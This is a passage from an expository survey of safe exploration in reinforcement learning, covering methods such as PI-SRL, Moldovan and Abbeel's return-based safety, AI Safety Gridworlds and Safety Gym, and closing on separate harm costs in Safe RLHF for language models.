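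PI-SRL's distance measure can also be misleading. It adds up differences in metres, metres per second, radians per second and the numbers that describe orientation. A helicopter tilted by 30 degrees, the limit for a crash, differs from a level one by only 0.26 in orientation, which is within the threshold of 0.3 unless the program rescales the measurements first. A helicopter about to crash could therefore count as familiar if its speed, position and rotation rate were close enough to those of a stored case.

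How well familiarity works also depends on how close the best policies come to danger. A good helicopter pilot stays near the target, far from every crash limit, so PI-SRL's familiar region moves away from danger as the agent improves. The same happens in pole balancing, where PI-SRL's riskier runs had 126 failures in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 in the next 8,000. The failure rate fell by more than half. In the parking task, however, the shortest route passes close to the obstacle, so the familiar region moved towards danger. García and Fernández acknowledge that when the familiar region borders the dangerous one, exploration will often lead the agent into an error.

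Controllability has a different weakness, which is that a crash can be perfectly predictable. Once an agent has learned that an action always crashes the helicopter, its prediction error for that action is close to zero, and the action counts as highly controllable. Only the low expected reward then keeps the agent from choosing it, so the method still relies on the crash penalty.

Early in learning, the errors are large partly because the agent's estimates are poor. Gehring and Precup acknowledge this, and it can help by steering an inexperienced agent towards actions for which its estimates are already good. But the agent has to try an action before it can measure the error, and by then it may have crashed. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that controllability only biases the agent's choices and sets no limit on them. A large enough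 expected reward can always outweigh it.

Despite these objections, unfamiliarity is still useful as a warning sign. It may be the only one available to an agent that has never crashed, and in the helicopter task it was enough for the agent to improve greatly on the baseline without crashing. Its main weakness is that it describes only the agent's present state. A familiar state may be one step away from an error, and García and Fernández left detecting such states to future work.

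## Safety as the ability to return

One way to recognise a state that leads to trouble is to check whether the agent could get back from it. Skiers do this when they avoid an easy slope because the valley below has no lift. Pieter Abbeel, who had worked on the Stanford helicopters, took up this idea at Berkeley with Teodor Moldovan. Their 2011 workshop paper, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposes three definitions of safe exploration, each for a different kind of machine.

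| What the agent must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Stay able to return to where it started | A robot crawling through earthquake rubble, where it could get stuck |
| Keep its expected reward above a minimum | A chemical plant that tries new settings but still has to cover its expenses |
| Stay within a list of safe states | A helicopter, for which experienced pilots can write the list |

The pilots' list gives ranges for position, orientation, speed and rotation within which the helicopter would land safely if someone shut off its controls. These ranges are much stricter than the competition's crash limits, which allowed a helicopter to be nearly 20 metres off target and spinning almost twice a second, a state from which few pilots would expect it to land safely without controls.

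The plant's minimum applies to expected reward, so good results can make up for bad ones. Hans and colleagues had applied their gas turbine threshold to every step. Nobody can list the rubble's safe states in advance, so the robot has to work out where it might get stuck.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

A full conference paper with the same title, by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), develops the definition of safety as the ability to return. It starts from ergodicity, the property that an agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Informally, in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

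Most exploration algorithms with a mathematical guarantee assume ergodicity. Under that assumption no visit to a state does permanent damage, so the algorithms can favour states they have rarely visited. A real helicopter breaks the assumption because it cannot take off again after a crash. The competition's simulated helicopter was ergodic in effect, because after every crash the next episode began with an intact helicopter at the target. The penalty was the only record of the crash.

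Textbooks often use the word for something stricter. As Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, the classical definition requires that under every fixed policy the agent ends up in the same group of states, wherever it starts. A city where every street runs both ways meets Moldovan and Abbeel's condition but not this one, because a bad policy could leave cyclists from different districts circling different blocks forever. (The more common name for the weaker property is "communicating".)

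Baumann and colleagues also give an example of how an average can hide an irreversible loss. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe one earns 80. But a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips, so over 23 or more trips the safe route has the higher expected total.

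### Getting home when recalled

Requiring a certain return would rule out almost everything, since even a careful pilot can meet a freak gust. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level δ. They suppose that someone may recall the agent at any moment, perhaps because fuel is running low. A policy is δ-safe if the agent can then get home with probability at least δ. In symbols, an outbound policy πₒ is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

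E[ P(πᵣ leads from S_T back to s₀) ] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the home state, T is the time of the recall, and S_T is the state the agent has reached by then under πₒ. At each step the recall comes with probability 1 − γ. The expectation E averages over the recall time, chance events on the way out, and the agent's belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways the world might work.

Suppose a cyclist exploring a new district has a 10% chance of being recalled before leaving home and another 10% chance at each junction. The cyclist's policy is to pass two ordinary junctions and then ride down a lane too steep to climb back up. The only way home from the bottom is a footbridge, which the cyclist believes has a 60% chance of being open.

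- The recall comes before the descent with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and then the way home is certain.
- Otherwise, with probability 0.729, the chance of getting home is 0.6.
- The total is 0.271 + 0.729 × 0.6 = 0.708.

The policy is safe at a level of 0.7 but not at 0.75. If the cyclist learned that the bridge was definitely open, the same ride would be perfectly safe, even though the streets had not changed.

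### Simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each.

Listing the safe states and actions and forbidding the rest does not always work, because whether a state is safe can depend on the policy. In one counterexample, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other keeps repeating a risky action until it is certain to end in a trap. Similarly, a cyclist might accept the risk of riding across a frozen pond once but not 500 times, yet a list can only permit or forbid the crossing. Lists like the pilots' work only if the states on them stay safe however long the agent remains there.

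The definition of δ-safety requires a single return policy for all the worlds the agent considers possible. Requiring only that some way home exists in each world would ignore whether the agent knows which way to go. Suppose a valley has two roads out, one leading home and the other to a dead end that the cyclist can't leave, and the cyclist doesn't know which is which. A way home exists in both possible worlds, but the cyclist has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

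Planning in an average of the possible worlds can also overstate the cyclist's chance of getting home. Suppose the way home leads through a gate that is either permanently unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged world, each push has an independent 50% chance of opening the gate, so ten pushes would almost certainly be enough. In reality, if the first push fails, all the others will too. Moldovan and Abbeel make this criticism of the turbine method of Hans and colleagues, which used a best estimate of the transitions without accounting for its uncertainty.

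### A stricter test that a computer can run

Working out which policies are δ-safe is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also make it possible to solve quickly a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using one of those problems, 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. They turn the formula into a maze whose passages are open only if the matching values are true. To get home, the agent must go through one open passage for each clause, so it has a route home in at least one possible world exactly when the formula has a solution. Even finding out whether the chance of return is above zero can therefore be as hard as 3SAT.

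Their algorithm applies a stricter test that is easier to compute. It does plan in the averaged world, but it subtracts a correction for every move with an uncertain result:

σ(s, a) = sum over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s, a, s′) − p(s, a, s′)) ].

P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average under the agent's belief. The correction is zero if the agent knows the probabilities exactly and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected chance of return is never higher than the real one. Every policy that passes the test is therefore δ-safe, though some safe policies fail it.

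For a move that either always works or never does, the correction is −2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that it works. At the gate, q is 0.5, so the correction is −0.5 per push. The cyclist needs two pushes on average in the averaged world, so the corrected chance of getting home is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, although the real chance is 50%.

The agent repeats the following steps:

1. It updates its belief with what it has just observed.
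2. It treats its current position as home and finds the return policy with the best corrected chance of getting back there from every other state.
3. It finds the policy that promises to reveal the most while keeping the corrected chance of return at δ or above. This is a constrained MDP.
4. It takes one action.

A constrained MDP can require the agent to choose some actions at random. In tests, this sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly, so Moldovan and Abbeel had it take the safest of the proposed actions instead.

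Repeating the calculation after every action closes a loophole in the definition. With a 1% chance of recall per step, a policy that would trap the agent after 300 steps still counts as 0.95-safe, because the recall usually comes first. This figure falls as the agent approaches the trap, so the program has to change course. But δ limits only the risk of each new plan, so risk can accumulate over the expedition. If 100 plans in a row each ran the full 2% risk that δ = 0.98 allows, the agent would have only a 13% chance of never getting stranded.

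### Pits and craters

In Moldovan and Abbeel's first experiment, the agent explores a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can go down any number of levels at once but climb only one at a time, and it sees only the squares around it. It knows these rules and is uncertain only about the heights. For comparison, Moldovan and Abbeel adapted R-MAX, a standard algorithm that rewards an agent for trying actions whose effects it does not yet know.

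The R-MAX agent went down into pits and stayed there. The safe agent avoided a drop until it had seen a way back up. In one case, it found one after a few more steps and then went down. The safe agent also explored more of the map in randomly generated grids.

In another grid, the stricter test limited the agent's exploration. Moving east would have revealed a lot, but the way back depended on one unseen square, and one of that square's five possible heights would have blocked the agent's return. The real chance of return was 80%. The test doubled the 20% risk of failure in its calculation, which lowered the estimated chance of return to 60%, so the agent moved east only if the user had set δ, the required chance of return, to 0.6 or less.

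The second experiment used height data from Mars. The agent was a simulated Mars Science Laboratory, a rover that could drive about 20 metres in the time a radio signal takes to bring new instructions from Earth. It explored two square kilometres for 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the agent learned by the reduction in entropy, which is its remaining uncertainty about the height of the terrain.

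| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety constraint performed badly because it soon got stuck in a crater. Planning in the averaged world without a correction performed just as poorly, even at a safety level of 0.98. Complete safety was impossible on this terrain. Planning at that level took about six seconds per step, compared with less than two without a constraint.

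These experiments favoured safety because the only danger was getting stuck, which also stops an agent from exploring. Caution therefore helped learning until the agent had avoided the obvious traps. After that, further caution reduced learning, and the rover learned nearly five times as much at a safety level of 0.70 as at 0.98.

### Adding danger to the way home

A rover can have a way back and still damage itself on the journey. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore required three things of any state that the agent visits:

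- a safety measurement, such as the steepness of the slope, is on the right side of a threshold;
- the agent can get there from states it already knows to be safe;
- it can get back through states that are also safe.

The agent does not know the safety measurements in advance, so it predicts them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby places are similar and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The agent starts from a small area known to be safe. It repeatedly picks the safe place with the most uncertain prediction, among those where a measurement might enlarge the safe area, then goes there by the shortest safe path and measures. Because the agent knows where each move leads, this method is much quicker to compute than Moldovan and Abbeel's.

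Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy. They tested it on a smaller area at the same Martian coordinates, 120 by 70 metres, where it explored over 80% of the safely reachable terrain. An agent that checked slopes but not return routes soon got stuck, while one that checked only return routes drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.

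They conclude that neither check is enough alone. This is true in their set-up, but it depends partly on how they modelled slopes. Their rover can in principle drive anywhere, and steepness matters only for safety, so requiring a way back does not rule out any location. In Moldovan and Abbeel's model, slopes that are too steep block the rover, so the same requirement keeps it out of craters. The two teams cite the same guide to the rover for different climbing limits, 5 degrees in 2012 and 30 degrees in 2016.

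The tested agent also did not have the full guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than their proof requires, because the required margins made the agent too cautious. For a 5% risk of failure, the proof's formula would have made them over a hundred times wider. Their method also assumes that the agent knows where every move leads. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues removed that assumption for environments without randomness in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*.

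### Harm that leaves a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel wrote in 2011 that a household robot should not damage objects or hurt people while it explores. But a robot that breaks a vase may still be able to roll back to its charger. Whether it has returned depends on what its designers include in the state. If the state contains only the robot's position, breaking the vase doesn't affect whether the robot can return. If the state also contains the vase, no policy leads back to the home state after the vase breaks, and breaking it counts the same as falling down the stairs. If the state contained everything, including wear on the wheels, the robot could never return and no movement would be safe. Later research on side effects deals with this problem.

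A test that checks only whether the agent can restore the original state would also permit temporary harm, such as a burn that heals or a delay to an ambulance that eventually gets through. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework partly remedies this because it can combine several limits, such as a deadline for returning or a minimum expected reward. But someone then has to describe the harm in advance, which the ability to return was supposed to make unnecessary.

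Some useful actions are irreversible. In 2011 Moldovan and Abbeel assumed that an agent could reach its goal and then return to the start, and expected this to hold in most interesting problems. It does not hold for felling a tree or operating on a patient. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) include a simple case in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a set of test tasks for robots that learn without anyone resetting them. A robot has to pack a box and can mistakenly tape it shut while it is still empty. Taping the full box is part of the task, so a robot that avoided every irreversible action could never complete it.

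Avoiding traps is still difficult for current methods. In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, a simulated arm moved objects around a table. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects fell just as often, but the arm could always recover them. In a simpler task, the agent had to get past a trap whose pull was stronger than its motors. Methods designed for safety or recovery also got caught there, including *Learning to Undo* (2025), which estimates the chance of returning to safe states and can reverse a harmful step. One method that planned with a learned model eventually learned to cross the trap at speed, but it got caught while exploring.

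### When the belief is wrong

The safety level δ is a probability under the agent's belief. If the real terrain has more craters than the agent expects, a policy that counts as 0.98-safe may strand the rover far more often than one time in fifty. The Amsterdam team's agent had the same weakness in the task where the helicopter itself varied.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know which is which before it chooses, and it cannot go back afterwards. To get any guarantee, researchers must either assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. Moldovan and Abbeel supplied prior knowledge in the form of a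 belief, while Turchetta and colleagues supplied a safe starting area and the assumption that nearby places are similar.

Plaut and colleagues instead have their agent ask a mentor what to do when it reaches a state unlike any it has seen, much as PI-SRL handed control to its baseline policy. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often, even if some errors are permanent. The proof assumes that similar states call for similar actions and that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had already shown in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without such assumptions, an agent must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe.

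## How AI safety researchers took up safe exploration

By 2015, researchers had defined safe exploration in several incompatible ways, such as limiting the probability of a crash or preserving the ability to return home. Four documents then brought the problem into AI safety research: a survey, a list of research problems and two sets of test tasks.

All four came out after the first helicopter competitions, but that does not prove the competitions influenced them. The best evidence of influence is a citation of the earlier work. Two works can also be similar because both drew on an older source, often in control theory or operations research (the mathematics of running things like factories and queues efficiently). If there is no citation or known shared source, we can only say that the works are similar.

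### A survey with two branches

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is important to perform reasonably "and/or" respect safety constraints, during learning "and/or" deployment. The two "and/or"s allow nine combinations, so the definition can include both an agent that crashes thousands of times in training but never afterwards and one that flies carefully from the start.

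The survey sorts methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. Most of the earlier work on helicopters, turbines and rovers fits into one of these two groups.

| Branch | Approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise the return in the worst case | Heger's 1994 method |
| Objective | Weigh return against risk | Geibel and Wysotzki |
| Objective | Maximise return within limits | Moldovan and Abbeel |
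| Exploration | Start from a teacher's policy | The Amsterdam and Madrid helicopter agents |
| Exploration | Learn from demonstrations | Abbeel and Ng |
| Exploration | Take a teacher's advice while learning | Hans and colleagues; PI-SRL |
| Exploration | Steer by a measure of risk | Gehring and Precup |

An example from Heger illustrates the first row. One policy averages 311 points but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310. An ordinary agent picks the first for the extra point, and a worst-case agent picks the second. But a worst-case agent also gives up reward to avoid disasters that may never happen. When another researcher, Gaskett, tested Heger's method in a grid with a cliff, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

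Much of this material is older than the competitions. García and Fernández cite Altman for constraints and finance for several measures of risk. They also cite robust control, the branch of control theory that designs controllers to tolerate errors in their models.

The competition plays a small part in the survey. García and Fernández repeatedly use helicopter hovering as an example of a dangerous task, and two of the 30 methods in their main comparison came from competition teams. They cite these teams for starting from a safe teacher, but do not adopt the competition's crash limits or scoring. They also write that the competition judged performance after learning, although from 2008 the organisers had counted every reward, starting with the first flight.

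They also argue that policy search, which includes evolving neural networks, makes it almost impossible to add safety mechanisms during learning, because nobody can tell from a network's weights what it has learned. The 2009 Amsterdam agent is a counterexample, because its alarm and fallback worked without any knowledge of what was inside the network.

The competitions do not seem to have settled what safety meant. In a survey written after most of them, García and Fernández list more than a dozen forms of risk and conclude that such variety makes a common benchmark difficult to design.

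### The helicopter that climbs away from the ground

A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made safe exploration one of five research problems. Their subject was accidents, in which a system built for a task produces results that its designers neither wanted nor expected. (*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the problems with real cases.)

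An agent that explores badly in an Atari game loses some points, but in the real world it may destroy itself or get stuck. Amodei and colleagues mention robot helicopters that hit the ground or damage property. They think an agent should often be able to foresee such dangers with very little information. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about the animal to see that the book is safer.

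"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then describes how engineers often get around the problem. In its example, a robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground overrides its learned policy with a "hard-coded collision avoidance sequence", such as spinning its propellers to climb. The example is hypothetical, and the paper cites no source for it. The override resembles the Amsterdam alarm, but the danger is different, because the competition's crash limits did not include the ground and counted climbing too far as a crash.

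Amodei and colleagues use the helicopter to show when overrides are not enough. An override works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. The competition met both conditions because the organisers had reduced failure to four numerical limits. An agent that runs a power grid could fail in far more ways than anyone could list.

Their suggested remedies come largely from existing research. They refer readers to surveys by García and Fernández and by Pecka and Svoboda. They cite Abbeel and Ng for learning from demonstrations, and Moldovan and Abbeel for staying where actions are reversible. They also suggest allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, so that a helicopter may dive if the policy can pull out in time. This closely resembles the backup policy of Hans and colleagues, whom they do not cite.

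Amodei and colleagues mention the competitions in one sentence. They propose a suite of toy environments with dangers that a clever agent could predict, and say that "autonomous helicopter competitions" and Mars rover simulations already provide this to some extent. They cite a source for the rover simulations but not for the competitions. They probably mean the reinforcement learning competitions, since a contest between real aircraft would hardly count as a toy environment.

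In the same sentence, *Concrete Problems* warns that agents could overfit to catastrophes peculiar to one simulator. Whiteson and colleagues had varied the wind in 2008 for a similar reason, but *Concrete Problems* does not credit them, so this is only a resemblance. The proposed suite would contain many kinds of danger, both physical and abstract, but would still punish a careless agent with an extremely negative reward, as the competition did.

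### An island surrounded by water

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of this kind, built at DeepMind. The suite covers eight safety problems, each illustrated on grids of at most ten by ten squares. Every task has a reward R, which the agent sees, and a performance function R*, hidden from the agent, which measures what the designers actually want.

In one task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in its way. Pushing the box down into a corner is the quickest route, but nobody can then move the box back, so the hidden score deducts 10 points. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives the totals:

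| Route | Reward R | Hidden score R* |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

The hidden score, like the score in the helicopter contest, is a single number that combines task performance with a penalty for damage, but here the agent cannot learn from the penalty. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that stays safe by doing nothing may score lower than one that finishes the job unsafely.

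"AI Safety Gridworlds" calls a task a specification problem when the agent's reward, R, differs from the hidden score, R*, and a robustness problem when the two are identical. It classes safe exploration as a robustness problem, so that task does not need a separate hidden score.

In that task, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. The robot is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its distance in squares from the nearest water, and it must keep that number above zero even while it is learning. The helicopter agents received no separate measure of danger.

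Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The agents could not use the distance measurement as a constraint and ignored it. An agent's final return does not reflect those early accidents, so the researchers plotted them separately.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" lists three published definitions of safe exploration: being able to return, from Moldovan and Abbeel; achieving a minimum reward, from Hans and colleagues; and satisfying a side constraint, from Turchetta and colleagues. It uses the third, which links its island environment to earlier work on Mars rovers. It also cites the 2015 survey and the Stanford team's aerobatic helicopters, but neither of the competition teams in the survey. It ends by suggesting that "maybe one day"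 researchers could hold safety competitions on a successor to its suite, though the helicopter contest was apparently not considered as a precedent.

The island is small and nothing in it is random. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), which still uses the island as a test, notes that an agent can just remember a sequence of moves. The competition's organisers had tried to remove this weakness from their own test.

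### A separate cost

OpenAI released a much larger suite in November 2019. The announcement, *Safety Gym*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray, Achiam and Amodei wrote the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Amodei was also the first author of *Concrete Problems*.

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot moves around a cluttered arena. There are three robots (a simple point-like one, a car and a four-legged one called Doggo) and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box). Each pairing of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. The lowest has no dangers, which leaves 18 environments for testing safety. These contain different mixes of forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes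 at random in every episode.

At each step the agent receives a reward for progress on its task and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Hitting a pillar doesn't end the episode, which always lasts 1,000 steps. The task is a constrained MDP, in which the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average total cost per episode at or below 25.

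Ray and colleagues measure the return and cost of the finished policy, and one more quantity that covers the whole of training:

cost rate = total cost during training / total number of steps.

An agent whose average training episode just meets the limit has a cost rate of 25 / 1,000 = 0.025.

Safety Gym ranks every agent that breaks the limit on unsafe steps below every agent that keeps it. No amount of reward makes up for a finished policy that exceeds the limit by averaging 30 unsafe steps per episode, whereas in the helicopter contest a long run of excellent hovering could offset a late crash.

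### Why Ray and colleagues separated cost from reward

Ray and colleagues object to penalties in the reward for two reasons. A designer can't work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. And even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't make the agent safe while it is learning.

They also reject the ability to return as a general definition of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. In support of their own definition, they cite Altman's mathematics of constraints and the practice of systems safety, including NASA's rules, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. They do not cite Geibel and Wysotzki, who proposed a separate limit on crashes in 2005 and also drew on Altman's earlier work.

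One objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong, in which case constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human feedback, just as it can learn rewards. They also expect costs to transfer better between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture and do not test it.

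### What the first agents achieved

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that ignore the cost. The two Lagrangian versions maximise

return − λ × (cost − limit),

and keep adjusting λ, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In effect, λ is a crash penalty that the algorithm sets for itself. The fifth method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty from scratch at each update.

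The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's results set to 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. With Doggo they got almost no return, although PPO had learned to walk and do the tasks with no limit on cost. CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. This surprised Ray and colleagues because it contradicted the 2017 paper in which Achiam, Abbeel and two others had introduced CPO. Each average comes from only three training runs per environment.

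The limit of 25 also allows a great deal of unsafe behaviour. The point robot and the car trained for ten million steps, so an agent that exactly met the limit throughout would still act unsafely in 250,000 of them. The Madrid helicopter agent of 2008 crashed three times in about 90 million decisions during its test. A crash is far worse than brushing against a vase, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The Madrid agent also began with a safe controller, whereas the Safety Gym agents had to discover the dangers themselves. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms like the ones they tested have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

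### Safety Gym's successors

Ray and colleagues let the designer choose the limit. They used 25 in their own experiments but did not derive it from any real standard. Other researchers kept using 25, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still tests agents in 1,000-step episodes with that limit.

Those tests use *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls "a modern successor" to Safety Gym. Safety-Gymnasium adds tasks with speed limits and tasks with several agents. *GUARD* (2023) also builds on Safety Gym. Both keep Safety Gym's separation of reward and cost.

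Some researchers have found an average limit too weak. An agent can average 25 unsafe steps per episode by having none in half of its episodes and 50 in the rest. *SB-TRPO* (2025) treats constraints as hard limits and reports how likely each method is to complete an episode safely, a measure that resembles Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk. For the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it flags methods that are safe less than half the time.

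Other researchers have returned to the idea of a fallback by using safety filters, which check an agent's actions and replace those that are too dangerous. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, with a suitable filter, an agent can eventually perform as well as one trained directly under hard constraints. In its experiments, even approximate filters greatly reduced violations during training, and sometimes eliminated them, while the agents performed at least as well as those trained with ordinary constrained methods.

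*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) applies separate costs to operations research, the field where much of the theory of constraints originated. It criticises other benchmarks for leaving out the complexity of real industry. Like the competition, it can also end an episode early and include penalties in the reward.

The newest of these suites is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). It runs on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Its eight tasks include one in which a spider-like robot has to keep some of its legs off the ground. The limit is again 25. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe learning methods for 500 million steps each, and none was best across all tasks. One of the methods subtracts the cost from the reward, as the helicopter contest did. Learning to act safely from camera images remains largely unsolved.

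Their main comparison uses the cost of the finished policy and leaves violations during training to an appendix. That choice suits a simulator, where accidents during training do no harm, but Ray and colleagues had made those violations the central concern of Safety Gym.

### Did the competitions fix the definition?

Some of the competitions' rules recur in later benchmarks, but the later papers cite other sources for them or none. This suggests that the competitions did not set the definition of safety, because if they had, later benchmarks should use their rules and credit them.

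| Rule | Helicopter contest | Island | Safety Gym | Link to the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure ends the episode | Yes | Yes | No | Shared older source: tasks such as pole balancing |
| One score covers task and damage | Yes | No, separate constraint | No, separate cost | None; the later suites dropped the rule |
| Damage during learning counts | From 2008 | Yes | Yes | Resemblance |
| Designers define the dangers in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Resemblance |
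| Conditions vary between tests | From 2008 | No | Yes | Resemblance |

Counting damage during learning is the most striking similarity, but Ray and colleagues credit this practice to three papers from 2017 and 2018 that counted how often agents entered undesirable states in training. For random layouts, they cite CoinRun, a 2018 set of video game levels, rather than the generalized domains of Whiteson and colleagues.

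The best evidence of influence is indirect. García and Fernández's survey cites the Amsterdam and Madrid teams, and all three later documents cite the survey. Ray and colleagues also cite Gehring and Precup, whose experiments used the helicopter task. These citations show that the competition helped researchers develop and test methods, but not that its definition of a crash or its way of penalizing one reached AI safety.

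Later papers can also change a definition while citing its source. Leike and colleagues cite the turbine paper by Hans and colleagues for the idea of a minimum reward, while Ray and colleagues cite it for the idea that people label states as safe or unsafe. In the turbine paper, people set a threshold for the reward of a single step, and the agent estimates which actions might cross it.

The Stanford helicopters are more likely than the competition to have influenced AI safety researchers. Abbeel worked on the helicopters, then defined safety with Moldovan as the ability to return, and later helped create CPO, the method that struggled in Safety Gym. The competition's simulator was also based on Stanford's flights, so the competition and Abbeel's safety research both have roots in the real helicopters.

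Work on constraints had a separate history. García and Fernández describe a debt-collection system, used by New York State's tax department, that learned under legal, business and staffing constraints. Its developers published it in 2010, after the original series of helicopter contests had ended and before the contest returned in 2013.

By 2026, at least one account of the field's history left out the competition. Tomilin and colleagues write that researchers used to study safe reinforcement learning mainly in simple two-dimensional settings, and the oldest safety benchmark in their comparison is *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Nine years before that benchmark, the competition already had a helicopter task in three dimensions with four continuous controls.

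## Separate safety costs in training language models and robots

Researchers have also applied Safety Gym's separation of reward and cost to language models and to robots that follow written instructions.

A language model can be treated as a reinforcement learning policy, with the question as the state and the answer as the action. No formula measures how good an answer is, so the reward must come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the language model then learns to give answers that score highly.

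A single score is a problem when an answer is both helpful and harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Anyone asked to pick the better answer has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and people will weigh them differently.

### Two scores for one answer

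Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, separated the two judgments:

1. People label each answer as safe or harmful. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm.
2. They rank the answers to each question by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns a helpfulness score R from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns a harm score C from the harmlessness rankings and the labels.
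4. The language model trains to raise R while keeping C under a limit.

The cost model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of what people will say:

P(A is more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B))).

Rankings determine only the differences in cost between answers, but a limit needs a fixed zero point. The labels provide one, because training also pushes the cost of answers labeled harmful above 0 and the cost of answers labeled safe below 0.

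Asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately made their judgments somewhat more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall judgment.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues first wrote down a strict goal, which was to maximise the average reward while keeping C at or below 0 for every answer. They saw no straightforward way to guarantee this with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

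maximise E[R], subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

In the last two of the three rounds of training, d was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. The training problem is a constrained MDP in which each episode is one answer.

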